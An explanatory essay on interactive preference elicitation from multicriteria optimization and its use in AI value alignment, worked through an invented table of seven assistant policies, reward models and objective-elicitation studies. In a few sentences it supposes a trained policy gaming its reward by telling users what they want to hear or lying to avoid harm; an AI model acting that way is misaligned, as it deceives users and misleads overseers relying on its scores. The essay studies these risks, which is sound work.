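# Interactive preference elicitation from multicriteria optimization and its use in AI value alignment

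## Why ask for preferences during the search

Multicriteria optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choices in which several measures of quality conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to generate electricity, supply farmers and keep the shore from flooding. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood, so no way of running the dam is best in every respect. A program can compute the possible compromises, but somebody has to say which one is preferable. Preference elicitation means getting that person's preferences into a form that a program can use. In interactive elicitation, the person answers a question, the program uses the answer to compute new solutions, and the person looks at them and answers again. Researchers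 have been building such procedures since the 1970s.

AI value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions, involves the same kind of conflict. An assistant that refuses more of the dangerous requests it receives will usually refuse some harmless ones too. Developers of language models learn what people prefer mainly by showing them two responses and asking which is better. Multicriteria optimization uses more kinds of questions, and in its interactive methods people answer them while the search for a solution is still running.

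### Seven policies and three criteria

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an invented example. A company has seven candidate policies for its AI assistant, where a policy is a settled way of responding to requests. It has scored each policy from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, harm avoidance and respect for the user's choices (autonomy).

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
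| P1 | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| P2 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| P3 | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| P4 | 55 | 65 | 85 |
| P5 | 70 | 60 | 76 |
| P6 | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| P7 | 65 | 55 | 50 |

Each column is a criterion, a measure of how good a solution is in one respect (many authors say "objective"). Each row of scores is an outcome vector. The decision maker is the person whose preferences should determine the choice between the policies.

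P2, P5 and P6 each beat P7 on all three criteria, so P7 can be ruled out. One solution dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A solution that no other solution dominates is Pareto optimal, as P1 to P6 all are. Their outcome vectors make up the Pareto front. Choosing P7 would be a mistake for anyone who wants more of each criterion, whatever their other preferences, but the choice between P3 and P4 depends on what the decision maker values.

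The best value of each criterion on the front gives the ideal point, here (90, 85, 85), and the worst value of each gives the nadir point, (55, 40, 50). No policy reaches the ideal point because the criteria conflict. From these two points, a decision maker can see how much there is to gain or lose on each criterion. Both are easy to read from a table of seven rows, but the nadir point is hard to compute in problems with infinitely many solutions. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, report that no constructive method for computing it exists when the criteria are nonlinear functions. A common estimate finds the best solution for each criterion, then takes the worst score on each criterion among those solutions. Here that means looking only at P1, P3 and P4, which gives the correct nadir point, but in general the estimate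 is rough.

### The policy that no weights rank first

A value function is a formula that turns an outcome vector into one number, which is higher for outcomes the decision maker prefers. The simplest kind uses linear weights, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. With equal weights, P5 comes first at 68.7, ahead of P2 and P4 at 68.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy, P2 comes first at 71.5. P1, P3 and P4 each come first when all the weight is on their best criterion.

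P6 never wins. To see why, imagine a coin that selects P2 with probability 0.6 and P5 with probability 0.4. The average scores of this mixture are

0.6 × (75, 70, 60) + 0.4 × (70, 60, 76) = (73, 66, 66.4),

which equals P6 on harm avoidance and beats it on the other two. So under any weights (none of them negative) the mixture scores at least as high as P6. But the weighted score of the mixture is itself an average of the weighted scores of P2 and P5, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. One of P2 and P5 therefore always does at least as well as P6, and strictly better as soon as helpfulness or autonomy has any weight. If all the weight is on harm avoidance, P2 beats P6 by 70 to 66. A Pareto optimal solution in this position is called unsupported.

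A decision maker who judges an assistant by its weakest side would choose P6. Its lowest score is 66, compared with 60 for P2 and P5 and less than 60 for the rest. This is a sensible preference, but linear weights cannot express it.

One good reply is to use the mixture. Hayes and colleagues point out that if a system may choose at random between policies, mixtures of the ones that linear weights can find will match or beat everything else on the front. A decision maker who cares about averages loses nothing, because the mixture's lowest average score is also 66. But if she cares about what each user gets, the mixture fails, because every user gets either P2 or P5 and therefore a score of 60 on something. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients, who would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Whether P6 belongs on the list therefore depends on which of these the decision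 maker cares about, and somebody has to ask her because no set of weights contains that information.

### Before, after or during

Miettinen and colleagues classify methods by when the decision maker states her preferences: before the search for solutions, after it, or in the course of it. (A fourth class does without her.)

Asking for preferences before the search takes the least effort for everyone, because the decision maker supplies a value function and the program maximizes it. But she must weigh trade-offs she has never seen. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An engineer writes one reward formula covering everything that matters, trains the system, checks its behaviour, then adjusts the formula and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. The result may still be far from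 the best available, since the engineer has tried only a handful of formulas. The engineer has also made a choice that belonged to somebody else, though nobody decided that this should happen. Their best evidence is a pair of studies on controlling a clutch, where fast engagement conflicts with smooth engagement. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several value functions and found some policies that were better than the original ones.

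A single number also does little to explain a decision afterwards. Suppose a household robot has broken a vase. If the robot uses one overall reward, its owner could learn that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. She could learn more from a robot that keeps its criteria separate, such as that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. She could then disagree with that estimate or with putting the dog ahead of the vase.

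Asking for preferences after the search avoids the guesswork of stating them in advance. The program computes the whole Pareto front, or a good sample of it, and the decision maker picks a solution from it. The usual tool is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and improves it over many generations. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced a widely used one, NSGA-II.

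1. From the current population of N solutions the algorithm picks parents, favouring the better ones, and creates N offspring by recombining the parents and altering the results at random.
2. It merges parents and offspring into one pool of 2N, so that a good old solution cannot vanish merely because a new generation has arrived.
3. It sorts the pool by dominance. Solutions that nothing dominates form the first front. With those set aside, the solutions that nothing remaining dominates form the next front, and so on.
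4. It fills the N places of the next generation front by front, until it reaches a front too large for the places left.
5. From that front it takes the solutions with the most empty space around them. The measure, called crowding distance, takes the gap between a solution's two neighbours on each criterion, divides it by the range of that criterion, and adds up the results. Solutions at either end of any criterion get an infinite distance and so go to the head of the queue.

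In the example, the sort puts P1 to P6 in the first front and P7 in the second. Suppose the next generation has room for five. P1, P3 and P4 stay because each has an extreme value. The crowding distances of the others are 1.31 for P2, 1.30 for P5 and 0.85 for P6, so the algorithm drops P6, only because it has close neighbours. Real populations are much larger, and something near P6 would normally survive, but the same rule still makes a search without preferences spread its effort evenly over the front, including the stretches that the decision maker would never consider.

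This gets worse as the number of criteria grows, because almost every solution is then best at something. Nearly the whole pool lands in the first front, and sorting by dominance hardly narrows it. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) add that people find it hard to pick one favourite from a large set.

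Asking during the search is meant to avoid both difficulties. In the routine that Miettinen and colleagues outline, the program first shows the decision maker the ideal and nadir points and one Pareto optimal starting solution. She then says what she would like changed. Depending on the method, she may give a reference point (a list of target levels), give a trade-off rate between two criteria, or choose among several solutions. The program computes new solutions to fit her answer, she picks the best so far, and the cycle repeats until she wants to stop. The program searches only the regions that interest her, and she considers only a few options at a time.

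### Learning first, deciding later

A stronger argument for interactive methods than these savings is that the decision maker learns during the search. Suppose she first asks for a helpfulness of 85 and a harm avoidance of 80. No policy offers both. P1 meets the first target but scores only 40 on harm avoidance, and P2 misses both targets. She now knows that moving from P2 to P1 gains 15 points of helpfulness and loses 30 points of harm avoidance. If she finds that trade absurd, she may also learn something about her own preferences. She then looks at P4, decides that autonomy matters more to her than she had thought, and ends up somewhere around P2, P5 and P6. The questions then become narrower, such as whether P5's 16 extra points of autonomy over P2 are worth losing 5 points of helpfulness and 10 points of harm avoidance.

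In *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) call exploration the learning phase and narrowing the decision phase. They also observe that preferences are local. How much autonomy a person would give up for helpfulness, for example, depends on how much of each she already has, so one set of answers given at the start could hardly cover the whole front. The program can also learn. In *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective*, Belton, Branke and colleagues treat the growth of the formal preference model as a counterpart to what the decision maker learns.

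The two kinds of learning can interfere with each other. A decision maker may make a request just to see what happens, but a program that fits one fixed value function to all her answers will treat the request as a settled preference. More worrying, if she changes her answers, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether she has learned something or been anchored by the first solutions she saw. Afsar and colleagues also report that interactive sessions are surprisingly short in real applications, and suspect that people find it stressful to give up one thing they have to gain another. A session may be short because the decision maker is satisfied or because she is tired.

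There is less direct evidence for asking during the search than its popularity suggests. Afsar and colleagues collected 48 experiments on interactive methods. Experimenters tested a single method in 24 of them, compared interactive methods with each other in 21, and compared an interactive method with one that asks afterwards in only 3. The case for asking during the search rests mostly on the reasoning above and on practical experience. It seems sound when the front is large and the decision maker is new to the problem. If there are only seven policies, she could just compare them in a table.

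### How language models learn from comparisons

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a labeler sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. In one example, a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. From many such pairs, the developers fit a reward model, a program that scores any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty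 for drifting too far from where it started.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects the labels to the scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The formula sets the probability that a labeler prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, the labeler prefers each with probability one half. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeler perceives each response's true score plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

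For each label, the reward model's loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a gap of −2 gives a loss of 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss small. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

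In multicriteria optimization terms, a reward model is a value function fitted to pairwise comparisons, and labelers normally make those comparisons before the search for a policy begins. They see real responses, which is better than weighing trade-offs in the abstract, but they don't see the policy their answers lead to and have no chance to say that it isn't what they meant. The labels also don't record the reasons for a choice. If a labeler prefers a polite email, the reason might be its courtesy or its practical usefulness, and a single score can't represent the two separately.

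The formula also does not distinguish between two very different situations. Suppose 100 labelers compare a response typical of P2 with one typical of P5, and 60 choose P2's. The fitted gap is 0.41 whether all 100 were torn and each leaned slightly towards P2, or 60 cared firmly about harm and 40 just as firmly about autonomy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats labelers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is harmless where people mostly agree, but where they don't, two reasonable annotators may simply judge differently, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of preference data generally.

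Comparisons still have the advantage of being easy for people, and evolutionary methods have moved toward them. Quadt and colleagues list 21 interactive evolutionary methods. Pairwise comparisons are used in 4 of the 10 published before 2019 and 8 of the 11 published since. They deliberately left out methods that require numbers from the decision maker, so the list cannot show how common those still are. But within multicriteria optimization, richer questions are found mostly in older decision analysis and interactive mathematical programming, and the newest evolutionary algorithms are unlikely to offer many.

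### Plural values, within a person and between people

"Plural values" can mean two things. The first, as *VALUEFLOW* (2026) summarizes it, is that there are several moral values, which can conflict and don't reduce to a single master value. On this view, even one person choosing alone from the table of policies may have to weigh conflicting values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, and that these preferences may be incomplete, so a person may consider two options neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. The second meaning is that people differ in their values. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use "value pluralism" when one system must balance several values and "jury pluralism" when it must answer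 to several people.

One person's indecision and a group's disagreement also need different remedies. Asking more questions may help an undecided person make up her mind. But if 60 people put avoiding harm first and 40 put autonomy first, no number of questions will make them a single decision maker, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their answers.

The argument that alignment is a multicriteria problem goes back to Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They observed that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems all require a system to weigh several factors that may conflict. They thought the usual approach for a rational agent, maximizing the expected value of a single utility, supports this poorly. They proposed keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing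 actions by a non-linear rule, meaning one other than a weighted sum.

Even if the criteria conflict, it may still be possible to combine them into one number. Judging a policy by its lowest score, for example, is a non-linear rule that does this. Hayes and colleagues accept that a known value function of any shape would rank all policies and reduce the problem to a single criterion. One technical obstacle is that a non-linear rule has to be applied to the totals a system accumulates, while ordinary reinforcement learning adds up separate rewards from each step. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the function before the search. The 2018 argument is convincing as advice to keep the criteria separate until the right person has said how to combine them. It doesn't show that they can never be combined, which would require something like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim about incomplete preferences.

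Someone has to set the criteria first, because no question can reveal how much the decision maker values autonomy if the outcome vector has no entry for it. The next step is to choose the questions, and each answer updates a model of the decision maker's preferences. The model is then used to select a policy from a list or train a new one. The last step is a test on cases that weren't used to fit the model, which may lead to revising the criteria and repeating the process. For example, if a decision maker agrees with all three of P5's scores but still dislikes it, the criteria are probably missing a fourth.

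## Setting the criteria and deciding what people judge

Papers on optimization usually start with the criteria already set. An engineer designing a clutch knows it should engage quickly and smoothly, and she can measure both. A company that wants its assistant to act on human values starts without such definite criteria. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and observed that guidelines for AI too often state values vaguely. Developers then have to work out what a value requires in their own system, and may do so inconsistently. In the example, somebody had to turn "respect the user's choices" into a column of scores, and that person influenced the result before anyone asked the decision maker a question.

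Omitting a criterion is more serious when an optimizer is searching for new policies, because raising the scores can make anything unscored worse. If all seven policies are equally truthful, the company loses nothing by leaving truthfulness out of the table. But if it trains an eighth policy to score higher on helpfulness, that policy might do so partly by telling people what they want to hear, and the table would not show the change.

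### From vague aims to a value tree

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's approach to this step, value-focused thinking, has people work out what they want before they compare options. The analyst mainly asks, "Why is that important?" Suppose the decision maker wants the assistant to add warnings to its medical answers. Asked why, she says that people might otherwise hurt themselves. Asked why that matters, she can give no further reason. Preventing injury is then a fundamental objective, something she wants for its own sake, and adding warnings is a means objective. Only fundamental objectives should serve as criteria, because otherwise a policy would score higher for adding warnings that nobody reads.

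The same aim can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of students, some of whom want knowledge only for the salary it brings while others enjoy having it. The same could be true of autonomy. One person might want the assistant to respect users' choices because users usually know what will help them, and another because they believe users have a right to choose badly.

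A value tree arranges the objectives from the overall aim at the top to more specific ones below. Harm avoidance might branch into harm to the user and harm to other people. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British civil servants, advises that lower objectives should be different cases of the aim above them, not ways of achieving it. "Refuse more requests" doesn't belong under harm avoidance because it is a way to avoid harm. Only the objectives at the ends of the branches need measures.

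### Four tests for the list

Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* lists nine properties that Keeney thought a good set of objectives should have. Several just keep the set small, clear and limited to things the choice can affect, but four need more explanation.

A complete list of criteria covers every consideration that might reasonably affect the choice. The three criteria in the example are incomplete because they leave out truthfulness and privacy, and policies could easily differ on both.

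The criteria should **not be redundant**, so that nothing the decision maker values counts twice. Two criteria can be correlated without being redundant. Cars with nicer interiors tend to cost more, for example, but buyers care about both the interior and the price. A better check than correlation is to imagine two policies that score the same on helpfulness and harm avoidance but differ on autonomy. If the decision maker prefers the one with more autonomy, then autonomy matters to her beyond its effect on the other two criteria. If she has no preference, the company can drop autonomy as a criterion.

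Each criterion needs a clear measure. Keeney and Gregory's *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) says that a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Suppose a company measures harm avoidance as the percentage of dangerous test requests that a policy refuses. This measure is unambiguous and easy to obtain, but hardly comprehensive, because it weights a question about picking locks the same as one about nerve gas and misses the harm done by bad advice in answer to innocent questions.

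The criteria should be preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off a person would accept between any two of them does not depend on the level of a third. A weighted sum is valid only under this condition. When two policies have the same autonomy score, the autonomy terms in their sums cancel, so the level of autonomy cannot affect which policy ranks higher.

The decision maker who judges an assistant by its lowest score violates this condition. She might compare a policy that scores 75 on helpfulness and 70 on harm avoidance with one that scores 70 and 60. If both score 76 on autonomy, their lowest scores are 70 and 60, so she prefers the first. If both score 50 on autonomy, the lowest score is 50 for each, so she is indifferent. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical sign of such a problem is that a person won't state a preference because "it depends" on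 another criterion. If an analyst presses her for a number anyway, the number she gives will be misleading.

Sometimes redefining the criteria is enough. In a study of military energy policy that Simon and Siebert describe, analysts merged the likelihood of an attack and the size of its impact into one objective, vulnerability, because neither means much without the other. For an assistant, the likelihood and severity of misuse could likewise be a single criterion. Setting a minimum level can also help. If the decision maker's trade-offs change only when harm avoidance is very low, requiring a score of at least 50 removes P1, and she can weigh the remaining policies normally. If neither change works, the value function needs a different form.

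### How much people leave out

The obvious way to get a complete list is to ask the decision maker what matters to her. In three experiments with business students, Bond and colleagues tested how well this works. The students wrote down every objective relevant to a decision. Then, on a master list of about 30 objectives, they ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked those they had already written down. In the second experiment, they ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, students looking for a summer internship had a week to think and got a reminder halfway through.

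| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives named unaided | Relevant objectives recognized only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, ranking a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, a week to think | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students left out slightly more than half of their own objectives, including important ones. In the second experiment, 35 percent left out the objective they later ranked first. In the third, students rated the objectives they left out 6.8 out of 9 for importance and the ones they named 7.4.

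The high ratings suggest that the ease of ticking a box and the ideas suggested by a long list were not the main reasons students ticked objectives they had not written down. A more serious objection is that the lists divided objectives finely. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing one's résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers, and a student who wrote down only one of these has not forgotten much. Students could match one of their own objectives to several entries, which reduces the problem. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

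A similar gap appeared at Seagate Software, where Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories and let them revise their lists. On average, each named 14 of the 39 objectives on the combined list, which the managers then agreed described what the company wanted. Executives with different jobs would naturally mention different objectives, so this is weaker evidence that people forget objectives, but it is good evidence against asking only one person.

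Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested several ways to help people list their objectives. After 295 students had made a first list, those asked only to check it added 0.55 objectives on average. Those told that people typically miss more than half of their significant objectives added 2.77, and those also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The additions were about as important as the original entries. Giving people four examples at the start did not lead them to list more and may have narrowed their thinking.

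A full master list helps people identify their objectives better than a few examples do. In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) studied 71 stakeholders in five Swiss wastewater decisions. The stakeholders named 3.3 objectives on average without help and 12 with a master list. For each decision, five to nine participants were enough to produce all the objectives found. An assistant with users in many countries probably needs more participants than a regional wastewater decision, but finding the criteria should still take far fewer people than weighing them. A sensible order is to have each person write a list alone, challenge them to double it, and only then show them everyone else's objectives.

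A language model could draft the master list. Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six decisions that experts had already analysed, and scored the results from 1 to 7. The objectives were understandable (median 6.25), but the sets were incomplete (2.75) and redundant (3 for the absence of redundancy). For automated driving, for example, the model left out speed and comfort. Better prompts and expert criticism together improved the sets, and a current model might need less help, since GPT-4o Mini is now old. The decision maker would still have to say which objectives are hers, even if the draft were perfect.

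### Judging decisions or judging results

Once the criteria are settled, the company must choose what to show people. It can ask about single decisions, such as which of two replies is better or which of two patients should get an organ. Or it can ask about results, such as whether a system with fewer deaths on the waiting list is better than one with longer survival after surgery.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that people should judge results, because questions about single decisions confuse means with ends. Someone who always picks the sicker of two patients may be dismayed to learn that more people die under that rule. Zilberstein and colleagues would instead have people say what they want the system to achieve and have a program work out which decisions achieve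 it. Those answers also remain useful when the organ supply or medical practice changes, since people's aims may stay the same even if the best rule changes.

The argument also applies to assistants because a policy determines the reply to everyone who sends a given message. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask which medicines are dangerous to combine, and 20 of them intend harm. A labeler who compares two replies will probably picture one worried parent. Nobody asks her whether helping 9,980 people is worth the risk from the other 20, although choosing a policy means making that tradeoff.

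Single decisions have advantages too. Most people can tell whether a reply is rude or evasive, but have no experience of weighing a five-point change in average autonomy. Judgments about results also depend on somebody's forecast of those results, and if the forecast is wrong, people have approved something they won't get. And averages can conceal what happens to individuals. A policy that lies to one user in a thousand may have excellent scores, and a person reading the lie would object at once. (Some priorities concern the rule itself, such as treating like cases alike, and may not be visible in any single reply.)

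Judging results seems better than judging single replies for deciding trade-offs between criteria, because the policy determines those trade-offs. Single replies are better for checking whether the scores measure what they should and for discovering criteria that nobody listed. A decision maker considering P5 should therefore see both its scores and a sample of its replies, including some of the worst.

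### When a reward model does the measuring

Anyone who counts refusals in the same set of replies should get the same refusal rate. Helpfulness can't be counted this way, so a company may instead train a separate reward model for each criterion, asking labelers which reply is more helpful and then which one better respects the user's choices. Only the differences between the learned scores have meaning, so the company must also decide what 0 and 100 stand for.

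Some errors in these scores average out. If a model's score for one reply is typically off by 20 points and the errors are independent, the average over 400 replies is typically off by about 1 point (20 divided by the square root of 400). Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors. If the model gives 10 extra points of harm avoidance to any reply with a warning, a version of P5 that always adds warnings would score 70 instead of 60 and appear as safe as P2, however many replies the company scores.

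Reward models can also overlap. Labelers who like a reply may rate it highly on everything, and both helpfulness and autonomy seem to involve doing what the user asked. Suppose the company's autonomy score is half autonomy and half helpfulness. A decision maker who weights the three scores equally then gives helpfulness a weight of 1/2, harm avoidance 1/3 and autonomy only 1/6. P5 would win if the three criteria had equal weight, as she intended, but with these weights P2 wins by 70.8 to 67.7.

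The third problem, drift, appears when the company optimizes the scores. Suppose the true helpfulness of candidate policies has a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, both following a bell curve. The best-scoring of 100 candidates will appear about 28 points better than average but will really be about 22 points better, because high scores come partly from lucky errors. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are 43 and 34, so the overestimate grows as the company searches more candidates.

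Training can make this worse. The reward model learned from an earlier model's replies, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards different replies that score highly, including some that do so by mistake. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model limits the damage but doesn't correct the scores. With several criteria, the least accurate reward model tends to exaggerate gains the most, so the decision maker may give up real helpfulness for autonomy that exists only in the scores. People need to score fresh replies from each new policy before she relies on that policy's column.

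### Signs of trouble in the answers

The current criteria can't explain some answers. P5 scores higher than P7 on all three criteria, so if a decision maker reads replies from both and prefers P7, no value function that rises with each criterion can explain her choice. She may do this once by mistake, but not five times. The analyst can ask her to score the replies on the three criteria herself. If her scores differ from the table, the measures may be wrong, and if they agree, a criterion is probably missing. Pairs of policies with almost identical scores also help test the criteria. She should find them about equally good, so a consistent preference for one suggests that she is responding to something the criteria don't cover.

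A person's reasons for a choice may identify a missing criterion. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied consultations in which citizens make choices and explain them, and a program estimates which values matter to each person. When choices and explanations conflicted, the program gave priority to the explanations and asked the person about the conflict. This approach improved the estimates. People can rationalize their choices, so it is better to treat an explanation as a suggestion for a new criterion than as proof of one.

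Omitting a criterion is most dangerous when it produces no strange answers. Suppose the decision maker cares equally about harm avoidance and truthfulness, but the model includes only harm avoidance. If truthfulness rises by half a point for every point of harm avoidance in the replies she sees, the fitted model will give harm avoidance about one and a half times its proper weight. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and Bond and colleagues expect it to be common in models built on the objectives people report. The model will predict her answers well until training produces a policy that avoids harm by lying to users. She can object to that policy only if someone is still asking her questions when it appears.

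## Asking for target levels: reference points and classification

Once the criteria have scores, the most direct question to ask the decision maker is what scores she would like. Andrzej Wierzbicki built a method around this question in the late 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, he suspects that a senior official who faces a long series of comparisons will send the analyst away. He also doubts that people think in weights. He has goals, and if he can meet them he may try to do better. When he goes shopping, for example, he knows he needs milk, bread and a shirt for his son, and he might add a toy if he has enough money.

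His program therefore asks the decision maker for a target level on each criterion, and the list of targets is the reference point. The program replies with the best solution it can find and asks whether she accepts it or wants to change her targets. A shopping trip is weak evidence about how officials think, but asking for targets has a practical advantage. She can set them before she knows what is possible, then learn this from the program's reply.

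### From a target to a policy

The program needs a rule for choosing a solution based on the target. Goal programming, an older technique, picks the solution closest to the target, which goes wrong when the target is too modest. Suppose the decision maker asks for 65, 55 and 50, which happen to be P7's scores. Goal programming then picks P7, because its distance from the target is zero, even though P2, P5 and P6 beat it on every criterion. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, connects this with Herbert Simon's observation that people tend to stop searching once they have something good enough, though a computer has no reason to stop there.

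*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki 1980, a working paper that became a journal article in 1982) describes the behaviour Wierzbicki wants by imagining a boss with an ideal staff. The boss sets the targets and the staff work out a plan. If the targets are out of reach, the staff get as close as they can. If the staff can beat the targets, they do so without asking the boss how to divide the surplus.

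The achievement function puts this into a formula. Write z for a policy's score on a criterion, q for the target and r for the criterion's range, which is the ideal value minus the nadir value. The policy's achievement is

smallest value of (z − q)/r + ε × sum of all the values of (z − q)/r,

where ε is a small positive number. The program picks the policy with the highest achievement. The ranges in the example are 35, 45 and 35. The table leaves out the ε term and shows the result for two targets, with the separate gaps for the first.

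| Policy | Helpfulness gap | Harm avoidance gap | Autonomy gap | Smallest, target (70, 70, 70) | Smallest, target (70, 60, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.571 | −0.667 | −0.429 | −0.667 | −0.714 |
| P2 | 0.143 | 0 | −0.286 | −0.286 | −0.571 |
| P3 | −0.286 | 0.333 | −0.571 | −0.571 | −0.857 |
| P4 | −0.429 | −0.111 | 0.429 | −0.429 | −0.429 |
| P5 | 0 | −0.222 | 0.171 | −0.222 | **−0.114** |
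| P6 | −0.057 | −0.089 | −0.114 | **−0.114** | −0.400 |
| P7 | −0.143 | −0.333 | −0.571 | −0.571 | −0.857 |

If she asks for 70 on every criterion, P6 wins at −0.114, ahead of P5 at −0.222. After seeing P6, she decides she would accept less harm avoidance for more autonomy and moves the target to (70, 60, 80). Now P5 wins at −0.114. Both winning values are negative, so neither target is attainable. With a target of (65, 55, 50), P2 wins at 0.286 while P7 gets 0. The winning value is positive, which means she could have asked for more on every criterion.

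### Why the formula has a second term

Suppose the company also has a variant of P6 that scores 67 on helpfulness instead of 68 and is otherwise identical. With the target at 70 on everything, both policies have the same smallest gap, −0.114 on autonomy, so a program that compares only the smallest gaps might return the variant. The variant is weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no policy scores higher on every criterion, although P6 scores higher on one and ties on the others. With ε at 0.01, the second term breaks the tie in P6's favor, giving P6 −0.1169 and the variant −0.1172.

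Wierzbicki proves that ε limits how favorable a trade-off the method can miss. With ε at 0.01, the program never returns a solution from which giving up one unit of some criterion would gain more than 1 + 1/ε = 101 units of another, with the units scaled by the ranges. If ε is too large, the sum dominates the formula, which then starts to behave like linear weighting. In the example, P5 overtakes P6 for the first target when ε reaches about 0.52.

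### How a target reaches the policy that weights miss

No linear weights rank P6 first, but a target equal to P6's own scores, (68, 66, 66), does. With that target, P6 gets exactly 0. Every other policy scores below P6 on at least one criterion, since otherwise it would dominate P6 or tie with it. Its smallest gap is therefore negative, so P6 ranks first as long as ε is small.

The earlier proof against P6 relied on weighted scores averaging across a mixture of P2 and P5. Smallest gaps don't average this way. With the target at P6's scores, P2 gets −0.171 and P5 gets −0.133, but the mixture gets 0 because its average scores can match P6's even though neither policy comes close.

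The same reasoning applies to any Pareto optimal solution, apart from those that the limit on bargains excludes. The decision maker can therefore reach any of these solutions by moving the target, without stating a weight.

Wierzbicki's procedure also helps her explore other solutions. After finding a solution, the program shifts one target at a time by the distance between the original target and that solution, and shows the solution for each shift. The target (70, 70, 70) is 6 points from P6, and raising the autonomy target to 76 gives P5. These extra solutions give a rough picture of the whole front if the original target was far from it, and a detailed picture of the neighbouring solutions if it was close. Targets can also be curves. An economist can draw the path she would like inflation to take, and a model can compute an attainable one.

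Wierzbicki proves only that the gap between target and solution shrinks to zero if the attainable outcomes form a convex set and each new target moves towards the solutions just shown. He proves nothing about whether the final solution is the one the decision maker values most, and thinks that pursuing this would confuse the issue because the aim is to find a compromise in terms of goals.

### How the scales affect the result

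When the target is unattainable, the ranges in the formula help decide which policy comes closest, although Wierzbicki treats them as a technicality. Suppose the decision maker asks for (70, 72, 76). P5 wins at −0.267, just ahead of P6 at −0.286. The company then drops P1 because its harm avoidance is unacceptably low. P1 was never going to win, but it had the lowest harm avoidance and the highest helpfulness, so removing it shrinks the harm avoidance range from 45 to 25 and the helpfulness range from 35 to 20. P5's 12-point shortfall on harm avoidance now counts for −0.48, and P6 wins, even though the target and both policies' scores on the objectives are unchanged.

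Fixing the ranges at the start of the session is one remedy, but asking for two levels on each criterion is better. In the 1998 version of the method, the aspiration level is what she hopes for and the reservation level is what she wants to secure if at all possible. Each score is rescaled linearly, from 0 at the reservation level to 1 at the aspiration level. If she hopes for (70, 72, 76) and sets all three reservation levels at 60, P6 gets 0.375 and P2 and P5 get 0, whether or not P1 is on the list. Her answers now set the scale, so each point counts for more on a criterion where the two levels are close together.

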